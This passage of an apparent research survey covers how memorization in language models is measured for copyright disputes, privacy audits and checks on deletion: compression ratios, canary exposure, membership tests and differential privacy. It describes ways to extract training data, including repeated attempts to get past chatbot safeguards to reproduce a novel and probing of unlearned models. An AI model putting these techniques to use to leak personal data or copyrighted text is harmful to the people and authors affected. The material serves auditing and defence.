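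The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The court said that the weights of Stable Diffusion "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images. A language model's weights do not directly store the letters of a book either, so this cannot settle whether someone can recover the work. But Lemley and Cooper note that the English case involved a different model, images instead of text, and different evidence, so both courts could be right about the facts before them.

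Neither the OpenAI ruling in Munich nor the Getty ruling is final. GEMA's case against OpenAI is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Getty was due to argue its appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its chatbot Gemini, which concerns outputs rather than weights.

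According to Lemley and Cooper, no US court has yet decided whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work in its training data. US judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically an infringing adaptation of everything it was trained on. Two district courts have held that training on copyrighted books was fair use.

### Twenty-four matches in 20 million conversations

In September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organizations each asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The publishers' motion covers only training, but both sides have also measured how often ChatGPT repeats articles. As of 2 November, publishers claiming 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

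The two sides nearly agree on how rare verbatim reproduction is in ordinary use. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim reproductions, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found rates from 0.000002% for *The Intercept* to 0.00011% for the *Times*. The longest passages had 29 and 43 words, and the shorter one was below the usual 50-token minimum for a claim of extraction.

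Adversarial testing gave higher figures. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on the non-public models. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each. If the 2.6% figure applies to all 10.8 million works, at most about 280,000 articles are affected. But 4.4% of an 800-word article is about 35 words, and an extract that short may be a stock phrase or a quotation that many newspapers printed. The experts would need controls to rule that out.

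The two sides' figures measure different things. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports neither party, argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". (A use is transformative if it serves a new purpose, which favors fair use.) The conversation logs are better evidence of those outputs, although at a rate of 24 in 20 million, a billion conversations would still include about 1,200 reproductions.

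The logs are poor evidence of whether the model stored the articles, because few people ask a chatbot to recite an old news article, and filters may block the text when they do. The adversarial results are more relevant.

Other products reproduce long works much more readily. Rijo summarizes a Stanford study that tested four of them on the first *Harry Potter* novel. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of the book for $2.44, without attempts to get around its safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8% after 258 such attempts, while GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4% after 5,179. A court would probably consider spending $2.44 relatively little effort, but it is unclear whether 258 attempts would also count as little effort under the functional test.

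### The case for ACR in court

Schwarzschild and colleagues designed ACR for copyright disputes. A judge can understand that a four-token prompt produced twelve tokens of text, a developer cannot pass the test just by telling the model to refuse, and the court can set the threshold.

ACR has a real advantage against refusals only when a developer has retrained the model to suppress the obvious continuation, as in the attempt to make Llama 2 forget *Harry Potter*. If an instruction or filter blocks the passage instead, an expert with enough access to run the search can usually compute the passage's probability directly.

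ACR is also weak as evidence of copying because Schwarzschild and colleagues tested it mostly on single sentences and famous quotations, while copyright disputes concern articles, lyrics and books. Many of the quotations would be too short for copyright to protect.

Another problem is that ACR requires an exact match. In the taxi article that the *Times* put in its complaint, the newspaper wrote "its signature yellow cabs" and ChatGPT wrote "its yellow cabs", so the whole passage fails because of one missing word. An expert could test only the stretches that match exactly, but would then report several short matches instead of one long copy. The law is less strict. In 1947, a US appeals court wrote that infringement is "not confined to literal and exact repetition or reproduction".

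The prompts are also unlike anything a user would type. OpenAI called the *Times*'s prompts misuse even though they were the openings of the newspaper's own articles, so its lawyers would certainly say the same about a string like "urgesTOBE quote!". Lemley and Cooper have a good reply when the question is whether the weights contain the text. They argue that a prompt affects whether someone can observe a memorized text but does not put it in the weights, as long as the expert has ruled out the prompt as the source. The objection succeeds when the question is how easily the text can be extracted, because the existence of one strange prompt shows little about what users see.

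ACR's most serious weakness is that nobody has measured its error rate on the kind of text and model that a lawsuit would involve. US federal judges may consider a method's known or potential error rate when they decide whether to admit expert testimony. Researchers could estimate ACR's error rate with matched controls, but that would require many more slow searches.

### Measuring a whole book

Researchers who study books have used the book's own text as the prompt instead of searching for a short one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested about 200 of the roughly 200,000 pirated ebooks in Books3, a collection that Meta used to train Llama. They slid a window through each book, and at each position they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This took more than a year of processor time.

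The results differed greatly between books and between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probability was above 95% throughout *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Two older models of about the same size, Llama 1 65B and Llama 2 70B, had memorized much less of these books. The models had memorized little or nothing of many other books.

To check that such probabilities were not due to luck, the researchers also tested books published after the model was trained, such as sequels. The probabilities for these books ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶. Even the highest is about 34 million times smaller than the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot with one ticket.

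In 2026, Cooper and colleagues used this comparison to set a threshold for each book. Their procedure, which they call a census, was as follows:

1. Pair the book with a later one by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff.
2. Compute the probability of every 50-token passage in both books, using overlapping windows.
3. Remove passages from the later book that quote older text. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".
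4. Use the highest probability among the remaining passages of the later book as the threshold.
5. Report the share of the older book that lies in at least one passage above the threshold.

For Llama 3.1 70B, they also reported how much of each book would remain above a threshold 100,000 times higher:

| Book | Share memorized | Share above the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
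| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

A fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had only one passage above its threshold, so the method does not find memorization in everything the model trained on.

The threshold comes from the most predictable passage in one control book. Another control might contain a more predictable passage, and Cooper and colleagues are clear that the threshold does not guarantee a false-positive rate. Most of the memorized text remains above the higher threshold, which is reassuring. But the procedure removes quotations only from the control, so the shares may include the older book's quotations from other writers. A court would have to exclude those quotations before deciding how much of the author's own expression the model took.

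### Memorized, but not extractable in practice

Much of the text that counts as memorized in this census would never appear in practice. The probability threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was about 10⁻²¹. A user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a passage with that probability. At a thousand attempts per second, that many would take almost seven times the age of the universe.

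Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a definition of extractable memorization with two parts. A passage must satisfy both:

- **It is memorized.** Its probability is above the threshold set by the controls.
- **It is realistically reproducible.** A fixed procedure produces it within n attempts with a stated probability, such as 95%.

The second condition has the same form as the probabilistic test of Hayes and colleagues. If a user can make up to 100,000 attempts, a single attempt must succeed with a probability of at least about 0.00003. For a 50-token passage, the geometric mean of the token probabilities must be at least about 0.81. A mean of about 0.38 is enough to exceed the memorization threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*. Passages with means between these two values show clear signs of training on the book, but users would almost never get the model to produce them.

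This range contains most of the memorized text in *The Da Vinci Code*. 68.5% of the book is memorized, but only 12.3% is extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% if up to five edits per passage are allowed.

Cooper and colleagues chose 100,000 attempts as an illustration, and a court could reasonably choose a smaller number. Each test starts from the 50 tokens before the passage, so a user trying to extract the book this way would already need a copy of it, and would have to recognize the right continuation among the 100,000. However, beam search can find some improbable passages with far less computation than sampling, so 12.3% is not an upper limit. The definition allows for such methods if they take a comparable amount of computation.

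For *The Da Vinci Code*, the answer depends on the legal test. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition allows any means of reconstruction, so under it the census is strong evidence that Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of much of the novel. Lemley and Cooper doubt that there is a legal copy if extraction takes thousands of attempts, so even some of the 12.3% might fail their test. The two definitions agree on *Harry Potter*, which the model reproduces almost whole, and on *Sandman Slim*, which it does not reproduce at all.

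### What an expert could claim from a ratio of 1.2 or 6

Suppose an expert runs MiniPrompt on a 60-token passage of a novel and finds a 50-token prompt that reproduces it, for an ACR of 1.2. If someone has run the prompt and compared the output with the book, the expert could say that the prompt makes the model write the passage exactly, but not that the model had memorized it. By the earlier estimates, a 50-token prompt can hold about 750 bits and a 60-token passage of ordinary prose needs about 240, so the prompt could encode the whole passage three times over.

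The expert could claim memorization only if very few matched controls reached 1.2 in the same search. If too many did, that still would not clear the developer.

An ACR of 6 supports a much stronger claim. By the same estimates, a 50-token prompt is too short to encode 300 tokens of ordinary prose, so the expert could say that the weights supplied part of the passage. This claim fails if the passage needs less than 2.5 bits per token, which is possible for a list or a legal notice, so the expert should also report the passage's code length under a reference model. With that measurement and suitable controls, the expert could reasonably conclude that the model had memorized this passage or a near-duplicate.

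The result would leave several other claims unsupported. It covers 300 tokens, so it is not evidence about the other chapters. The model may have learned the passage from a review or a fan site instead of the plaintiff's book. Ordinary users may never type anything like the prompt, and the court would decide whether the weights are a "copy."

The kind of prompt also matters. If the 50 tokens are the words that come before the passage in the novel, nobody has tuned them to produce it, and a reader could type them. The expert could also compute the probability that the model continues with the passage and tell the court how many attempts it would take on average. A ratio from this kind of prompt would be better evidence than the same ratio from an optimized one, and the expert would not have to search for the prompt.

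## Which definition fits a privacy audit or a deletion check

Privacy cases usually concern much shorter texts than copyright cases. A phone number may take only a few tokens and occur once in the training data, and a single correct output is enough to cause harm.

### A phone number that ACR would miss

Suppose a ten-digit phone number takes six tokens, and a model gives it correctly in response to a 12-token question that names its owner. The ratio of output tokens to prompt tokens is 6/12 = 0.5, so the number does not count as memorized unless a search finds a prompt of five tokens or fewer. But the model has still leaked the whole number, and anyone who knows the owner's name can get it the same way.

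ACR limits the prompt's length so that the prompt cannot supply the text. Here the tester can rule that out more directly, because whoever wrote the question didn't know the phone number. A lucky guess is also unlikely, because even if the model guessed the area code from the owner's town, the other seven digits would leave ten million possibilities.

A shorter prompt wouldn't be better evidence. Ten random digits contain about 33 bits, and five tokens can hold up to 75, so a five-token prompt, with a ratio of 6/5 = 1.2, could encode the whole number. Only a prompt of one or two tokens would be too short to hold it. A prompt that short probably wouldn't name the phone number's owner, and the number reveals very little without that name.

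The privacy harm comes from linking a person to a detail such as a phone number, which a model may do without reproducing the training text. Satvaty and colleagues give the example of a training sentence that states John Smith's phone number. A model might output a different sentence, about calling John Smith yesterday and entering that number into a phone. Tests for exact or near-exact copies would miss this. It counts as *entity-level memorization*, which Zhou and others define as a model outputting some of the linked details in a training example when the prompt contains the others.

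Satvaty and colleagues also cite experiments on Meta's OPT models in which email addresses and phone numbers were easier to extract than street addresses. The models may have inferred some of the email addresses rather than memorized them, since many work addresses combine a name and a company.

### Secrets planted in the training data

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed a measure designed for short secrets. The tester plants a random secret, called a canary, in the training data. It has a fixed format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. After training, the tester ranks every possible secret in that format by the probability the model gives it. If there are N possible secrets, then

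exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

Exposure is roughly the number of bits the model reveals about the secret. With a billion possible secrets, a canary that ranks first has an exposure of about 30, and one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1.

In one experiment, the canary 281265017 ranked first with a code length of 14.63 bits. The runner-up differed by one digit and took 18.56 bits. Greedy decoding from the prefix would have missed the canary because the model's most probable first digit was 0, but a more careful search could still recover it.

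Exposure is closely related to the test with matched controls. The share of possible secrets that are at least as probable under the model as the true one is 2 to the power of minus the exposure. That share is a p-value with every possible secret as a control. The controls match the canary perfectly because the tester drew it at random from the same set. An exposure of 10 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001.

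To check that the measure means something, Carlini and colleagues tried to extract canaries from models with different exposures. With about a billion possible secrets, they always succeeded above 33 and never below 31. (They estimated exposure from a fitted curve, so it can exceed the true maximum of 30.)

Researchers audited Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on the messages of millions of users. They planted random word sequences between one and 10,000 times among a billion training sequences. The rarest planted sequences showed no sign of memorization, and those planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for extraction.

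An auditor can also compute exposure for a real secret if they know its format. Carlini and colleagues trained small models on the emails of individual Enron employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers. The ten numbers they tested had exposures between 10 and 52, and they could extract three within hours. An audit based only on extraction would have cleared the other seven. One of those was a social security number with an exposure of 22, which an attacker could find in about 240 guesses out of a billion possible numbers.

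Researchers still use the measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning, the extra training that developers give a finished model, because it can detect slight memorization even when the model's generated text shows none. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements.

Exposure depends on the set of possible secrets, so auditors can compare exposures only when the sets are the same size. Measuring exposure also requires planting canaries before training, which an outsider with a finished commercial model cannot do.

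### Membership tests and differential privacy

A simple membership test calls y a member if its saved bits exceed a threshold t:

L_R(y) − L_M(y) > t

The tester chooses t so that few non-members pass.

Whether a text was in the training data can be sensitive even if the model never outputs the text. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, describes a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' location, medical history and habits. An attacker might use the model's prediction scores to work out whether a particular patient in the training data has the disease.

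A successful membership test on a language model doesn't show that anyone can extract the secret. Nor does a failed test mean the secret is safe. Morris and colleagues concluded that such tests can't reliably identify an average training text, but that is little evidence about whether they can identify an unusual one.

Counterfactual memorization, the average gain from training with a text instead of without it, comes closest to measuring what one person's record contributed. It requires many retrained models, but developers can limit it in advance with *differential privacy*. A training procedure A has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible trained models,

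Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The guarantee is that adding or removing one record barely changes which models training is likely to produce. Smaller values of ε and δ make the guarantee stronger.

In the definition of differential privacy, let O be the set of models for which a membership test returns "member." The definition then limits the fraction of members the test detects to e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test can detect at most about 2.7% of members.

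The same inequality holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1, so

counterfactual memorization ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (average score without the text) + δ

The score could be the probability that a model answers with the correct phone number. If models that never saw the number get it right once in ten million attempts, models trained on it with ε = 1 can average at most 2.7 in ten million, plus δ.

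This guarantee covers one record. If the number appears in ten records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(10ε), or about 22,000 for ε = 1, so removing duplicates matters here too.

Carlini and colleagues tested differentially private training as a defence on a small model with one planted canary. Ordinary training gave an exposure of 31, and they could extract the canary. Private training with the same optimizer kept exposure between 1.1 and 3.2, even when ε was a billion, which guarantees nothing in practice. The best private model had a test loss of 1.26, against 1.17 with ordinary training, and private training was 10 to 100 times slower. An audit can therefore find no memorization even when the formal guarantee is meaningless, and low exposure does not replace a guarantee.

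### Extraction within a realistic budget

The most direct measure of a leak is how many attempts an attacker needs, as in the probabilistic test of Hayes and colleagues. If each attempt has a probability q = 5% of producing the correct number, an attacker needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of getting it at least once.

The attacker would then have 59 answers, most of them wrong. If the wrong ones are all different, the correct number will probably stand out because it comes up about three times. If the model often repeats the same wrong number, the attacker has to try the candidates, which is easy with phone numbers but harder with passwords on a site that locks the account. An auditor should therefore report how many different answers the model gave as well as how many attempts it took.

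| Measure | Formula | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| ACR | Target length / length of shortest prompt | The secret and, for the usual search, the weights |
| Exposure | log₂ N − log₂ rank | The secret, its format and the model's probabilities; for canaries, access before training |
| Membership test | L_R − L_M > t | The text, the model's probabilities, a reference model and known non-members |
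| Counterfactual memorization | Average score with the text − average score without it | The training data and the ability to retrain many times |
| Extraction within a budget | 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p | The secret and permission to query; probabilities make it much cheaper |

Extraction within a budget is the most practical choice for an outside auditor with a list of people's details. A developer should add canaries before training, because canaries can reveal weak memorization that extraction would miss. ACR adds little in either case.

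### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer has good reason to claim that a model is anonymous. The main guidance on such claims is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities. The Board says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, so authorities must judge each model separately.

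A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data it was trained on. The first is the likelihood that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods. The second is the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology.

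Extraction within a budget fits this standard best. The standard doesn't require a prompt to be shorter than the output, so the 12-token question would count against the developer. A low average extraction rate isn't enough, since the conditions apply to every person. Authorities also have to consider direct access to the model, so filtering a chatbot's output does not make the model's weights anonymous.

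The EDPB lists the ratio of training data to weights among the things developers may document, but the ratio offers weak reassurance about any one person's data. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, about ten weights could store a ten-digit number.

CNIL (2025) takes the opinion to mean that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because they memorize. Its 2026 guidance says that most such models need tests with actual attacks, and recommends starting with easy ones. It lists rare records, duplicates and training without differential privacy among the warning signs. CNIL also says that a quick test can confirm memorization if the model repeats training data, but cannot rule it out. Both authorities warn that resistance to one kind of attack is not evidence of resistance to another.

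Anonymity may also depend on who holds the data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July, say that the same information can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another. The guidelines take account of a September 2025 ruling by the EU's top court, according to the Maltese authority IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026). On this reasoning, a model might be anonymous for people who can only chat with it but not for the company that holds its weights. That distinction mostly disappears once the developer publishes the weights.

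Whether a model's weights can be personal data is disputed. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), writing for machine-learning researchers, argue that some models are themselves personal data because they memorize it, so the rights to access, correction and erasure extend to the weights.

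The EDPB's case-by-case position is between the two and seems to me to fit the technical evidence best. If a short question reliably returns someone's phone number, it matters little in practice that the number is spread across many weights. But models probably never output most people's details, and for those people Hamburg's view is harder to dismiss. The definition of memorization matters most for the cases in between, where a model outputs a secret once in a thousand attempts or the secret has an exposure of 22.

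### Checking that a deletion worked

The case for ACR is stronger when a developer claims to have deleted something. In the 2024 demonstrations, searching for short prompts recovered texts that the unlearned models no longer completed.

Later results are harder to interpret. In the tests on Zephyr-7B by Feng and colleagues, the ranking of RMU and NPO changed with the answer format, and even within one format the verdict on NPO depends on the statistic. These are the median ratios when the model had to write out the answer. The NPO column uses the version trained to forget that subject, and no version was trained to forget chemistry:

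| Questions | Original model | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.00 | 1.83 | 2.75 |
| Chemistry | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.57 and 1.63 |

By this measure, both methods made the targeted answers harder to elicit, RMU more so than NPO. But the search tended to succeed on a larger share of questions under NPO, perhaps by using longer prompts.

All the medians are above 1, so by Feng and colleagues' own standard both methods failed on most questions. But the ratios evidently count only the tokens the search added after the question, not the question itself. If two added tokens produce a five-token answer, the ratio is 2.5. Two tokens can hold about 30 bits, which may be enough to pick out the right answer when the question is already in the prompt. Without ratios from a model that never learned the subject, nobody can tell how much of the 1.25 is leftover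 knowledge.

An experiment by Łucki and others, cited by Feng and colleagues, illustrates why a ratio below 1 would not have settled whether the knowledge was deleted either. After unlearning with RMU, a model scored 29.9% on the biology questions, close to guessing. Further training on five examples from outside the deleted material raised its score to 62.4%, against 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples can hardly teach the answers to some 400 more questions, so the model had probably kept most of the knowledge. A prompt search could miss knowledge that a little retraining brings back.

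### A method that passes the test

*Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) presents a method that stops a model from reproducing a text but deliberately keeps its knowledge of the content. With a stride of 5, the method picks one token after every five tokens of the text. It trains the model to shift probability there from the original token to the next most probable ones, and to keep its original predictions elsewhere.

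They tested it on models with 6 to 8 billion weights. For articles the models had learned almost perfectly, the longest sequence of words appearing in the same order in both the output and the original, even with gaps, fell from between 270 and 380 words to fewer than 12. Scores on four standard benchmarks stayed roughly the same.

Russinovich and Salem then ran the ACR search on the first five sentences of *Harry Potter*, using the original models and versions treated with strides of 5 and 2. The treatment lowered the ratios below the threshold of 1. Rephrased sentences that the models had never seen had about the same ratios as the original sentences did after treatment. They are a useful control, but with only five of them the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, so even a clear failure could not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

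The result supports the claim about exact copying, but it would be poor evidence of erasure. In an invented example, the original model gives every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99. A stride of 5 changes eight tokens. If each of those now takes 10 bits to encode and the other 42 keep their probabilities, the passage takes about 81 bits. A reference model at 3 bits per token would need 150. The treated model still saves about 69 bits, a strong sign that it trained on the passage, but ACR may fall below 1 because greedy decoding goes wrong at the first changed token.

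Russinovich and Salem acknowledge that a determined user could still extract information with a series of yes-or-no questions. This matters little for a novel, since copyright protects its wording, but it would defeat the purpose of deleting a phone number. If the model answers correctly, 34 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any ten-digit number.

### Comparing with a model that never had the data

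A sound deletion check would include a *retain model*, which is what Feng and colleagues call a model trained from scratch on everything except the data to be deleted:

1. Train the retain model in the same way as the original, leaving out the target texts and their near-duplicates.
2. Run the same search, with the same limits, on the original model, the unlearned model and the retain model.
3. Repeat each search from several random starts, since luck affects which prompts it finds.
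4. Accept the deletion only if the unlearned model's scores are about the same as the retain model's.

A comparison with a retain model, one trained without the texts, would help interpret the attempt to make Llama 2 forget *Harry Potter*. Short prompts could reproduce 57% of the texts before unlearning and 50% afterwards. If they could also reproduce 50% from a retain model, the unlearning would have removed everything the test could detect. If they could reproduce only 5%, it would have removed about an eighth of what the test could detect.

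The comparison also detects deletion that goes too far. Some methods lower the probability of the deleted text, and can make it less probable than text the model has never seen. If the true phone number ends up as the least probable of ten billion, the deletion would count as a success under ACR, but an attacker who knows about the deletion could identify the number by finding the least probable one.

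Unlearning exists to avoid the expense of retraining a large model, but that expense depends on when the data entered the model. In the 2024 experiment on Phi-1.5, the data on the invented authors was added in fine-tuning, so a retain model would have needed only a second fine-tuning run on the 3,800 questions not marked for deletion.

For data from the main training run, planted secrets, or canaries, offer a less demanding check. A developer can plant several hundred canaries before training, use the method under test to delete half of them afterwards, and measure the exposure of the deleted ones. If the deletion worked, their exposures should look like those of random strings that the model never saw, with about half above 1 and only one in a thousand above 10. A method that removes these simple, artificial strings could still leave a real person's details in place, because those details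 may appear in many documents in different words.
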